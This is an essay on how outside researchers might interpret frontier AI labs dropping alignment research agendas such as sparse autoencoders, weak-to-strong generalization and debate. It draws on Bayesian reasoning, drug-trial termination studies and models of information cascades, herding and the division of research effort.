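|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning, growth | Small rise after strong results in 2020, large rise in 2023 with ChatGPT and open models | Too thin | Attention later moved to rewards that a program can check | Strong | Does not apply | Mostly opportunity |
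| Debate, after 2020 | Negative result and departures close together | University and government researchers took it up | They kept the goal and changed the rules of debate | Strong | Too thin | Mixed, with evidence shaping the research |
| Superalignment, growth and closure | Papers followed results, code and grants; work continued after the closure | Too thin | Some staff took the agenda to Anthropic | Strong | Too thin | Growth mixed; staff moves mostly opportunity |
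| SAEs, growth | Outsiders started early; activity rose around the tool releases | Outsiders published before the labs' largest studies | People joined from several areas of interpretability | Strong | Does not apply | Mixed |
| SAEs, after March 2025 | Results and decision on the same day | Too thin | Some moved within interpretability, a few left it | Strong among those who stayed | Too thin | Undecided |
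| Interpretability funding | Money grew after the negative results | Too thin; several investors had ties to labs | Goodfire's pitch moved away from SAEs | Weak in the investors' announcements | Too thin | Opportunity for researchers; investors' reasons unclear |

The timing of growth in preference learning is the most informative. The partial count of papers rose only slightly after OpenAI's 2020 results on summaries, then rose sharply when cheap methods and open models arrived, which resembles what happened with the Kinect. Opportunity does not explain all of the growth, though, because ChatGPT also gave millions of people evidence that a model trained with preference learning was useful.

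Debate shows the strongest engagement with earlier results. Later theorists worked directly on the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had stopped OpenAI's team. People who were just following a grant would have had less reason to do that. But Irving took the agenda with him when he moved between employers, so where the work happened depended heavily on who hired him.

OpenAI gave no scientific reason for dissolving the Superalignment team, so outside researchers learned little from the closure about whether weak-to-strong generalization worked. If evidence was guiding them, most should have kept working on it, and at least some did. The papers from 2026 support this better than those from May 2024, because the earlier papers were already under way when the team closed, and OpenAI's one-year student awards would probably have run out by 2026.

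The responses to OpenAI's 2026 reorganizations are too recent to classify. The four outside assessors gained an opportunity, but Apollo Research also had a scientific reason to look.

### Why the SAE case is hard to separate

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and its decision to reduce its work on them in the same post. If a reader dropped SAEs a month later, we can't tell from the date whether the results or the decision influenced them.

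Independently published negative studies help separate the effect of the results from the effect of a lab's decision. The Stanford steering benchmark and the early work on unlearning came out before the March post, when no lab had publicly withdrawn, so a researcher who read them and changed course before the post could not have been reacting to it. One commenter reported leaving mechanistic interpretability around then. That is very little evidence about a field, but a survey could find others by asking people when they stopped and what they had read by then.

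These studies are weaker evidence that outsiders independently reached the same conclusion, because most of them shared researchers or SAEs with the Google DeepMind team. Trainees who worked with the team may also have sensed its doubts and so guessed that jobs would become scarce well before the public did.

One could also compare people tied to Google DeepMind with researchers who hoped to work at Anthropic or Goodfire, which did not cut back on SAE research that spring. The second group saw the same negative results but lost less by continuing to work on SAEs. If they left as quickly as the first group, lost opportunities would be a poor explanation. If they mostly stayed, opportunity would look more important, although they might also have stayed because they had seen favorable results that Google DeepMind had not. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

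### When evidence creates the opportunity

Resources sometimes change for reasons unrelated to whether the research works. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) reports that US scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had trouble getting funding as relations between the countries worsened, and tended to change topics. The political tensions gave them no reason to think their old topics were scientifically worse.

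More often, both causes are present and hard to separate. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) describes physicists who moved toward new experimental opportunities and also toward new theory about quantum gravity. Experts on particle colliders mostly stayed in their field, possibly because huge investments in machines such as the Large Hadron Collider had secured their work for years. But governments fund a collider partly because physicists have good reasons to expect it to find something, so a young physicist who chooses the field for its funding is also responding indirectly to those reasons.

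After the Zika outbreak of 2016 and 2017, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader targeted call for research on dangerous pathogens. A scientist who applied was responding to money, but the money was there because of evidence that the disease mattered. But NIH staff told Myers that they also use such calls to fill gaps, which are often subjects that scientists have been avoiding. Funding is therefore not always a sign that experts think a subject is promising.

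Evidence can also depend on opportunity. Most of the negative studies of SAEs used Gemma Scope, so Google DeepMind's free tools helped outsiders discover the method's weaknesses. If the company had released nothing, more people might have gone on believing in SAEs because few could have afforded to test them.

The five questions identify the immediate cause of an individual researcher's move, which may itself have another cause. Suppose a student stops studying SAEs because Google DeepMind no longer hires people to work on them. She is responding to opportunity, even though the job disappeared partly because of an experiment. Anyone who treats the lab's decision and her departure as two separate judgments against SAEs counts the same experiment twice.

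## How much a lab's withdrawal should change an outsider's mind

How much an outsider should learn from a lab's decision to drop a research agenda depends on how often labs drop promising agendas and how often they drop unpromising ones.

### The calculation

Suppose she gives an agenda a 40% chance of being promising, and thinks that in a typical year labs drop 30% of promising agendas and 60% of unpromising ones. Out of 100 agendas like this one, 40 are promising, and labs drop 12 of them. The other 60 are unpromising, and labs drop 36. So 12 of the 48 dropped agendas are promising, or 25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

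P(promising, given withdrawal) = (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.25

If labs instead drop 50% of promising agendas and 55% of unpromising ones, the withdrawal lowers her estimate only to about 38%. Labs might drop agendas at these rates if reorganizations determined the outcome in most cases. Suppose that in five cases out of six, a reorganization determines the outcome, and 54% of these agendas end regardless of merit. In the remaining sixth, researchers judge the agendas and drop promising and unpromising ones at the original rates. The combined rates are then exactly 50% and 55%.

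A lab's continued investment is also evidence, so an outsider who would lower her estimate if the lab withdrew has to raise it if the lab continues.

| Labs drop promising agendas | Labs drop unpromising agendas | Her estimate after a withdrawal | Her estimate after a year of continued work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 55% | 38% | 43% |

One month of continued work is very weak evidence. At the first pair of yearly rates, it raises her estimate from 40% to about 41%.

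When a lab drops an agenda, an outsider's estimate that the agenda is promising should depend on the rates at which labs drop promising and unpromising agendas only through their ratio. If labs dropped just 3% of promising agendas and 6% of unpromising ones, her estimate would still fall from 40% to 25%. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for alignment research, so she has to guess them from what she knows about the lab.

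### What makes the decision more or less informative

Besides running experiments they never published, people inside a lab may have tried the method on models that outsiders can't access. If a method works on small models but fails on the largest ones, university researchers who can test only small models would see it succeed.

The people who decide to withdraw may also be giving up their own work, which makes them less likely to exaggerate its faults. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, had put a lot of energy into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists interests and biases among five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which expert to trust. The others are the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, and track records. Track records don't help much here, because there are so few past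 withdrawals to check. In one of them, OpenAI stopped its experiments on debate, which went on to produce useful results at other labs.

Labs also drop promising agendas because of resignations, product deadlines and short planning horizons, so a lab's withdrawal is weaker evidence that the agenda itself was failing. OpenAI, for example, disbanded its Superalignment team after a dispute over computing power and the departure of the team's leaders.

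### Unpromising for whom?

A lab that drops an agenda has judged it less valuable than something else the same people could do. If a year of work on SAEs is worth 5 points to a lab and a year studying its own unreleased model is worth 6, the lab should switch. An outsider has no access to that model, and her best alternative may be worth 3, so she should stay with SAEs even if she agrees with all the lab's estimates.

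The lab and the outsider can also have different time horizons. A method with a 10% chance of working within two years and a 40% chance within ten may be useless to a company planning its next release but a good choice for someone starting a doctorate. Their goals can differ too. A company that mainly wants reliable products may have no use for research on a danger that worries the outsider more.

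*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) treats deferring to someone as preferring to make decisions using that person's opinions instead of your own. The outsider can therefore adopt the lab's 10% and 40% without adopting its goals, combine them with her own priorities, and carry on with the method. If she knows something the lab doesn't, such as a much cheaper way to train the same tool, she should try to work out what the lab's researchers would think if they knew it too.

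### When the results are public

A withdrawal matters less once the outsider has read the results behind it. One piece of evidence can make another redundant, which is known as screening off. According to the definition in LessWrong's *screening off*, evidence B screens off evidence C from a claim A if

P(A, given B and C) = P(A, given B)

*Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the example of a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9%, but if you already know the sprinkler is running, learning that it is night changes nothing. Yudkowsky argues that experts' opinions work similarly. The truth affects which arguments are available, and the arguments affect what experts believe, so someone who fully understands the arguments has little left to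 learn from the experts' agreement.

A method's quality affects its test results, which in turn affect the lab's decision to keep or drop it. Suppose 20% of promising methods and 80% of unpromising ones fail a certain test, and the lab drops 70% of the methods that fail and 20% of those that pass. It then drops 30% of promising methods and 60% of unpromising ones, as in the first calculation.

| What the outsider learns | Her estimate, starting from 40% |
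|---|---|
| The lab dropped the method | 25% |
| The method failed the test | 14% |
| The method failed, and the lab dropped it | 14% |
| The method passed, and the lab dropped it anyway | 73% |

The failed test changes the outsider's mind more than the lab's withdrawal does, because the withdrawal is only an unreliable sign that the test failed. Once she knows the test result, she learns nothing more from the withdrawal.

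An outsider who knows the result of a lab's test can completely disregard the lab's decision to withdraw only if the test is all the lab knew about the method's quality. Yudkowsky concedes that we always rely on authority to some extent, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that nobody has mentioned and may rely on intuitions that take decades to acquire. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published their experiments on SAEs but wrote that they hoped to explain their broader pessimism in more detail later. Until they did, readers could still learn a little from the decision.

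### When there is only evidence of evidence

After a lab withdraws silently, an outsider has no results, only a reason to suspect that bad ones exist. Philosophers disagree about whether such a reason is itself evidence. Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, quote Richard Feldman's principle that "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P."

Branden Fitelson objected with a counterexample. Someone draws a card from a standard deck and shows it to John, and you learn only that it is black. This makes it more likely that John saw the ace of spades, which would prove that the card is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace is still 1 in 13.

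Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, accepts the counterexample but replies that the principle holds if, once you know whether the other person has the evidence, the news that made you suspect they had it does not count against the conclusion. The card case does not meet this condition. If John did not see the ace of spades, the chance of an ace is 3 in 51, and learning that the card is black lowers it to 1 in 25.

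Roche contrasts this with a more ordinary case. The head of your department has emailed that a meeting is tomorrow, but a trusted colleague is confident that it is today. You don't know why he thinks so. You should still take the possibility of a meeting today more seriously, because his confidence doesn't count against it, whether or not he has good evidence.

Most withdrawals are more like the colleague than the card. An important exception is when a lab closes a project because it succeeded and engineers now use the method in a product. If the outsider knew that the lab had no bad results, the closure would be a good sign for the method, and Roche's condition would fail. So she should look for signs that the company is using the method before she takes a silent withdrawal as bad news.

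### When two labs withdraw

If two labs drop the same agenda and each decides independently at the 30% and 60% rates, her estimate falls from 40% to 14%. If the second lab always copies the first, her estimate stays at 25%, where it was after the first withdrawal, because the second lab would have followed the first whether or not the agenda was promising. If the second lab copies half the time and otherwise decides for itself, her estimate falls to about 21%.

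Alvin Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice learns nothing more about whether the guru is right by counting his followers, just as someone learns nothing more by hearing a rumor from a fourth person if all four heard it from the same source.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that it is not always true that someone who copies another's judgment adds no evidence. A lab that copies another's withdrawal could add evidence, for instance, if its researchers had checked the first lab's work before deciding to follow it. But the outsider would need to know that they had checked.

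Frontier labs are seldom fully independent. Researchers move between them, read the same papers and sometimes use the same public tools. If two labs abandon SAEs after reading one study, the outsider should mostly update on the study. She should count the second withdrawal separately only to the extent that the second lab had its own experiments or reasons.

### A comparison with drug development

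Drug companies face a similar problem when a rival gives up on a drug. In medicine, though, researchers have measured why projects stop and how competitors react.

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development and Publication of Trial Results* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered pivotal trials, the large studies meant to support approval, and found that 344 failed. Two other studies looked at individual trials that ended early: *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) and *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*.

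| What stopped | Reasons that reflect on the treatment | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 344 drugs that failed in late-stage development | 57% efficacy, 17% safety | 22% commercial, 5% unknown |
| 28,561 trials in a public registry | 7.6% efficacy or futility, 3.4% safety | 37% too few participants, among others |
| 367 trials at German and Californian university hospitals | 22% scientific | 66% non-scientific, 10% no reason given |

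When a late-stage drug fails, the drug itself is the problem about three times out of four. When a trial stops early, the cause is usually something other than the drug, and the university list includes a category for the lead researcher's departure. To use drug development as a guide to labs, an outsider has to decide which of these a lab's withdrawal resembles. A team that loses its leader after ten months is probably more like a trial that stopped early.

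Stated reasons can also be misleading. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues checked whether genetic evidence linked each drug's biological target to the disease in clinical trials. Genetic support was weaker than in other trials not only when trials stopped for lack of efficacy, but also when they stopped for business reasons or because too few people enrolled, which have no obvious connection to genetics. Trials that stopped because of COVID-19 showed no such pattern. The researchers concluded that some sponsors had probably lost confidence in the treatment, whatever reason they gave. A lab that blames a reorganization may also have doubted the research, so an organizational explanation isn't proof that the agenda was sound.

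Outsiders also see the fewest results when a company's stated reason for dropping a drug is unrelated to the drug itself. Hwang and colleagues found published trial results for 40% of the failed drugs, but for only 8% (6 of 74) of those that companies dropped for commercial reasons.

### How companies react to a rival's failure

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied 10,639 projects in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Each project was one drug for one disease. He measured how much more likely companies were to end their own projects in roughly the six months after a rival dropped a drug. He counted two drugs as sharing a technology if they act on the same biological target in the same way.

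| The rival's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | up 109% |
| Different disease, same technology | up 17% |
| Same disease, different technology | no significant change |

In 2018, for example, the company Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocked the enzyme IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO blocker, citing that failure, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO blocker.

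Even the largest reaction was small in absolute terms. Companies ended about 1.2% of phase II projects in an average quarter, so a 109% increase raises that to roughly 2.5%. The great majority of projects continued for at least a while after a very similar drug had failed.

Two drugs that rely on the same idea might also fail separately at about the same time, without either company learning from the other. Krieger tested for this by looking only at projects too young to have finished their first phase II trial, and the reactions were about as strong.

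Companies with more evidence of their own paid less attention. Projects in phase III, the next and larger stage, did not react to phase II failures at all. Krieger's model describes a company's belief in its project as a weighted average:

belief = u × public signal + (1 − u) × private signal

Here u is how uncertain the company still is about its own project. Suppose a rival's failure lowers the public signal from 0.4 to 0.2. A company that has barely begun testing (u = 0.9) lowers its belief by 0.18, while one that has nearly finished (u = 0.2) lowers it by only 0.04. Similarly, a researcher who has tested SAEs on her own problem for two years should react less to a lab's withdrawal than a student choosing a first project.

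A failure in a different disease raised the exit rate by about 85% when few other companies were still testing the technology, but by only 7 to 16% when many were. Companies may have taken their rivals' persistence as a good sign or been waiting for those rivals' results.

AI labs differ from drug companies in several ways that weaken the comparison. Drug companies have to register their trials publicly, and Krieger could date most failures from company announcements, while a lab can gradually stop work on an agenda without telling anyone. Drug researchers can usually tell whether two drugs act on the same target, but alignment researchers have no agreed way to decide whether a failure of SAEs counts against another method of reading activations. Drug companies mostly want the same thing, an approved drug that sells, whereas a lab and an outsider may want different things from the same research.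 A rival's exit also leaves a drug company with a larger potential market, but a lab's exit tends to leave outsiders with fewer jobs and tools.

Krieger measured how companies reacted, but he acknowledges that his estimates can't show whether the extra terminations were wise.

### Questions to ask of a withdrawal

OpenAI gave no scientific reason for dissolving the Superalignment team, so outsiders working on weak-to-strong generalization saw it withdraw without explanation. Google DeepMind, by contrast, explained its decision about SAEs at length.

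| Question | OpenAI and weak-to-strong generalization, 2024 | Google DeepMind and SAEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check the results? | Only those from December 2023, which were mixed but encouraging | Yes, and other groups published related failures |
| What might the lab know that it hasn't published? | Up to five more months of work | Failed attempts, and its fuller reasons for pessimism |
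| Could something else have ended the work? | Yes, the leaders' departure and the dispute over computing power | Possibly, but the team gave scientific reasons |
| Did the people deciding give up their own work? | No, managers closed someone else's team | Yes |
| Was the agenda unpromising for the outsider's purposes? | OpenAI never said it was unpromising for anyone | For detecting known concepts, perhaps; for discovering new ones, much less clearly |
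| Who else stopped or continued, and did they decide independently? | Leike planned to continue the research at Anthropic | Other groups found similar problems, but several shared researchers or SAEs with the team |

For weak-to-strong generalization, a 50% chance of closure if the agenda would work and 55% if it wouldn't are more plausible estimates than 30% and 60%. Someone who gave the agenda a 40% chance of working before the closure should have ended up near 38%, and perhaps slightly higher after Leike, who knew the unpublished work, chose to continue it elsewhere.

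For SAEs, an outsider should first ask how closely the experiments match her own problem. If she wanted a detector for harmful requests, the published results alone were a good reason to try linear probes first, and would have been even if Google DeepMind had kept the SAE team running. Those results are much less relevant if she wanted to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The decision is then mostly evidence of the team's general pessimism, which she should weigh against her own experimental results.

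## Herding, information cascades and the division of research effort

A researcher outside a lab can weigh the lab's decision sensibly and still leave the rest of the field worse off, because other researchers watch what she does. If the lab drops an approach and she follows without sharing her own contrary results, the next researcher sees two withdrawals and learns nothing about those results. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of how groups go wrong in this way and how they should divide their members among competing approaches.

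### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people did, but not why. Suppose researchers are choosing whether to work on a new method that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time.

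The first researcher has only her own test, so she takes up the method if it passes. The second researcher can work out her result from her choice. He does what she did if his own test agrees with hers, and flips a coin if it disagrees, because the two results cancel out.

Suppose the first two researchers have taken up the method and the third researcher's test fails. She knows that the first test passed and that the second probably did too, so she still puts the chance that the method is sound at 57% and takes it up despite her own result. The fourth researcher realizes that she would have done this whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in. If only one of the first two had taken up the method, their choices would have canceled out, and the third researcher would have been in the same position as the first.

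If the method is in fact sound, the chances after two people are

both take it up: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 / 2) = 0.595

both reject it: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 / 2) = 0.195

they differ: 0.21

When they differ, the next two people face the same odds, so the share of cascades that are wrong is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below 0.1%.

| Accuracy of each private test | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong |
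|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

A cascade of a thousand people is therefore only slightly more reliable than one person working alone. If 101 researchers each ran a test that is right 70% of the time, published their results and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and general opinion favors A by 51 to 49. Ninety-nine of them have private tips that B is better, but the one with a tip for A chooses first. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip for A, so she goes with general opinion and picks A. Everyone after her does the same. Had she followed her own tip, the third person would have known about it and chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm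 she does to later people a "herd externality," and suggests that a group could gain by stopping its first few members from seeing one another's choices. He mentions academics who pick a "hot" topic as a possible case of herding.

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the idea in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. The experimenters secretly chose one of two urns, one with mostly light balls and the other mostly dark. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing their guess about which urn it came from. They earned money for guessing correctly. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. The sequences were short, though, so the experiment can't show how long a wrong cascade would last in a field with hundreds of people.

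A cascade might not last, because everyone in it knows that it rests on the evidence of the first few people, so a little public information can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when private tests are 75% accurate and someone occasionally publishes one extra test of the same quality. With no published tests, 81% of cascades are right. With an average of one published test per 1,000 people, the figure is 86%, and with ten it is 98%.

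### When a lab moves first

A frontier lab's early decisions are highly visible, and outsiders usually assume the lab knows more than they do. If the lab's test of a method is right 75% of the time and each outsider's is right 70% of the time, an outsider whose test contradicts the lab's should still follow the lab, because the lab has a 56% chance of being right. Every later outsider should follow too, so the field is right exactly as often as the lab is.

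If the lab's test were right only 65% of the time, the first outsider would trust her own test instead. Others would then learn something new from her choice, and the field would eventually settle on the right answer about 79% of the time. So the field can end up better informed when its leader knows slightly less. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which depends on outsiders seeing only the lab's choice.

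If people can see the evidence behind earlier choices, they can add each new test result to it, and enough contrary results will eventually change everyone's mind. Google DeepMind's March 2025 post on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was closer to this, because it described the experiments. When a lab stops publishing without explanation, outsiders see only its choice, which is when cascades form.

Labs also provide jobs, tools and computing power, which the basic cascade model leaves out. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when joining a crowd brings benefits of its own, conformity gets stronger as the crowd grows. If SAE researchers left only because they took Google DeepMind's decision as a bad sign, one good result could bring them back, but it might not be enough if they left because the jobs had gone.

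### Being wrong in company

People may also follow a crowd to protect their reputations. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know because they worry about how the labor market will judge them. The model assumes that able managers tend to see the same truth while poor ones see random noise, so a manager who disagrees with the others looks less able. Managers who fail together can "share the blame," as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, a lecture on the model. In a comment on the 1990 paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the assumption about able managers is mostly unnecessary, since such herding can occur even if their information is no more alike than anyone else's.

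Suppose a doctoral student thinks there is a 60% chance that an unpopular approach is right and a 40% chance that the popular one is. Her career gains 10 points if she picks the right approach, whichever it is. It loses 20 points if she is wrong alone and 5 if she is wrong along with everyone else.

unpopular approach: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

popular approach: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1

A researcher may join the crowd even though she thinks it is probably mistaken. Better evidence would not necessarily change her decision, because she already believes the right thing. She would need someone to make being wrong alone less damaging, for example by funding her for several years.

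Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the laboratory test, included a version that rewarded people for conforming, and again saw substantial cascades. Senior people may be less prone to herding. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model, tested on stock analysts, in which people with high reputations herd less because they trust their own information more and lose less from a bad outcome. If alignment is similar, an established researcher can disagree with a lab at less risk than a student who hopes to work there.

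The models slightly clarify what evidence would support Hendrycks's charge that interpretability researchers deferred too much to Chris Olah. Their deference would fit reputational herding if they kept doubts to themselves, or an information cascade if they had no strong evidence of their own and reasonably assumed that Olah did. It is hard to tell from published papers whether either happened.

### Why some people should work on the weaker idea

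Even a field without herding can put too many people on one approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favors the old theory by 51 to 49, so every chemist works on it. Then one experiment shifts the evidence to 51 to 49 in favor of the new chemistry, and every chemist switches. Each chemist follows the evidence, but as a group they put all their effort into one theory when the other is almost as likely to be right.

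Kitcher then considers two methods for solving the same problem. The first few people on a method help a lot, and later ones help less and less. If n people work on a method, its chance of success is

P(success) = p × (1 − e^(−k × n))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, k is how quickly it responds to more people, and e is about 2.718. If only one of the two methods can succeed and there are N researchers, the best number to put on the stronger method is

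n = (k × N + ln(p₁ / p₂)) / (2 × k)

Suppose there are 20 researchers, k is 0.2, and p is 0.6 for one method and 0.3 for the other. The formula gives 11.7 researchers for the stronger method, so 12 should work on it and 8 on the weaker one.

| People on the stronger method | People on the weaker method | Chance that one of them succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
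| 10 | 10 | 77.8% |

The twentieth person on the stronger method adds only about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the first person on the weaker one, even though everyone agrees the weaker method is half as promising.

Researchers who each pick the method most likely to work will all pick the same one. Kitcher found that a group can do better when its members want to win a prize. If everyone on the successful method is equally likely to win, a researcher's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people on it. With all 20 on the stronger method, each has a 2.9% chance of winning, while someone who switches to the weaker one has a 5.4% chance. People keep switching until 5 have left the stronger method, which raises the group's chance of success to 76%, close to the best possible.

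In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) gives a similar defense of the custom of crediting only the first person to make a discovery. He argues that the custom works well when a second success adds little benefit for society. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that this defense assumes findings replicate. If many published results are wrong, the second person to get a result has done something valuable but gets almost no credit for it.

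Some methods need a critical mass of people before they are likely to succeed. Kitcher models this with a different curve. Suppose the weaker method reaches its full 30% chance of success only with eight people. The formula gives one person a 1.3% chance and four people a 15% chance. The stronger method also needs eight people to reach its full 60%, so if all 20 work on it, each has a 3% chance at the prize. Nobody will switch alone, because their chance would fall to 1.3%. But if a laboratory director moves four people together, each of them has a 3.75% chance, and the whole group's chance of success rises from 60% to 75%.

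A frontier lab can move a whole team at once, which makes its withdrawal from a research area so disruptive but also lets it start work that no individual would start alone. The effect on the field depends heavily on whether the lab is moving people away from a crowded approach or removing the last viable team from a neglected one.

### How much researchers should share

A group can also stop trying different approaches too early because everyone hears the same disappointing results. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who learn from their own experiments and those of their contacts. In some conditions, the community was more likely to reach the right answer when its members knew less about one another's results, but it took longer to do so.

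Suppose doctors know that an old treatment works for 50% of patients, but don't know that a new one works for 51%. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment will help four or fewer about 35% of the time. If all the doctors hear of a few unlucky trials at once, they may all return to the old treatment, and then nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If the results spread slowly, some doctors will still be testing the new treatment when better results arrive.

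Zollman's 2010 follow-up, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, adds that stubbornness can serve the same purpose, because people with extreme initial opinions keep testing longer. Combining stubbornness with limited communication is worse than either alone, because the community then takes too long to agree.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran this kind of model under many more conditions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, when the problem is hard because the group is small, each experiment has few data points and the options are almost equally good. If the new treatment worked for 70% of patients, a ten-patient trial would mislead doctors only about 5% of the time, and they would have little reason to keep results from one another. Researchers rarely know which of these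 situations they are in, so the model is a poor argument for secrecy.

The more general finding, that a group should keep several options open for a while, holds up better. In *Better than Best*, for instance, simulated groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. A student who stops working on SAEs could likewise choose among several methods that outperform them on her problem, instead of adopting whichever one a lab has just endorsed.

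### A funder who corrupts nobody

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, show how a company can bias a field without persuading anyone to cheat or change their mind. Researchers honestly prefer different methods, and some happen to favor the company's product. The company funds the researchers who already use them. With that money, those researchers publish more, and newcomers learn from the most productive researchers.

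Holman and Bruner's example is a class of heart drugs. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which they did, but a large trial later found that they increased deaths. A company could have made its product look good by supporting those researchers, without bribing anyone.

For a simple version, suppose a field has equal numbers of researchers using methods X and Y, and funding lets the X group publish twice as much per person. If each new generation chooses methods in proportion to the papers it reads, the ratio of X to Y doubles every generation:

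1:1 → 2:1 → 4:1 → 8:1

After three generations, 89% of the field uses X. Each researcher has been honest, so checking individuals for conflicts of interest would not find the problem.

Frontier labs select people in similar ways, through hiring, grants and access to models. OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization first in its 2023 grants, and in 2026 it chose its four outside assessors and agreed on their questions with them. The assessors have good reputations, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI picked them because it expected favorable findings. But the selection model doesn't require a bad motive. If a lab finds some methods more useful, and its support makes the people who use them more productive, the next generation of researchers may see those methods as the normal way to do alignment research.

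### Was sparse autoencoder research overcrowded?

Smith and colleagues called the field somewhat overinvested in SAEs, which is a claim about how best to divide researchers among approaches. An approach is overcrowded when the latest researcher to join it would have contributed more elsewhere, even if the approach is good.

In Kitcher's example, 16 people on the stronger method would be four too many, but if the weaker method had a p of only 0.06, 16 would be the best number. So we can't tell from the number of SAE papers whether the area was overcrowded without some estimate of how promising the alternatives were. In 2024, few people had seriously compared SAEs with linear probes or prompting, so the field lacked this information.

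There is better evidence that research on improving SAEs' sparsity and reconstruction scores was crowded. Most SAE researchers had been working on this. When some of them tested SAEs on practical tasks, a few experiments changed many people's minds. This suggests that one more researcher would have contributed more by running such tests than by improving the scores again.

A shared but misleading measure of progress, free tools and admiration for the labs probably explain more of this than a pure information cascade does. Outsiders published SAE results before the labs' largest studies, and both enthusiasts and critics gave reasons in public. Bikhchandani and colleagues do warn that early, sketchy public information can set off a fad, such as the sudden popularity of oat bran after early reports that it lowered cholesterol. The first SAE results were much more careful than those reports,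 but they also drew people in before anyone knew whether the method would be useful.

A field can also overcorrect. If everyone who worked on SAEs had left because of the March results, no one would have remained to study their use for discovery, which still looked promising. The release of Gemma Scope 2 and new SAE papers in 2026 suggest this has not happened.

### Was debate's survival a healthy spread of effort?

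Researchers elsewhere kept working on debate after OpenAI's team stopped. By Kitcher's model, this was probably good for the field, because they partly solved the obfuscated arguments problem that had blocked the first team. Barnes and Christiano had helped by publishing a detailed description of the problem, so their successors knew what to fix.

But nobody planned this division of labor, and it depended heavily on Irving, who took the agenda with him as he changed employers. He was like Kitcher's laboratory director, who can supply a critical mass. If he had changed subjects in 2020, far fewer people might have worked on debate. Iterated amplification lost its main proponents at about the same time and does not seem to have found a comparable champion. Other agendas may have disappeared so completely that nobody thinks to list them.

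The groups also exchanged ideas despite having different employers, so a mistaken assumption could have reached all of them. Debate shows that a spread of effort can be valuable, but it's weak evidence that the field reliably produces one.

### What the models leave out

Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer once someone finds it. In alignment, researchers may adopt a method that seems to work and discover only later that it fails on more capable models. If many researchers adopt such a method, the harm goes beyond their wasted time, because developers may rely on the method.

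Kitcher also assumes that researchers know how promising each method is and how many people are working on it. On his *Division of Cognitive Labor* page, the philosopher Michael Weisberg writes that he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how Kitcher's and Strevens's models behave. In the model from *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), scientists explore an unknown landscape of approaches, and mixed groups of mavericks and followers often do best because the mavericks' discoveries make the followers more productive. The case for variety therefore still holds, though Kitcher's exact numbers don't.

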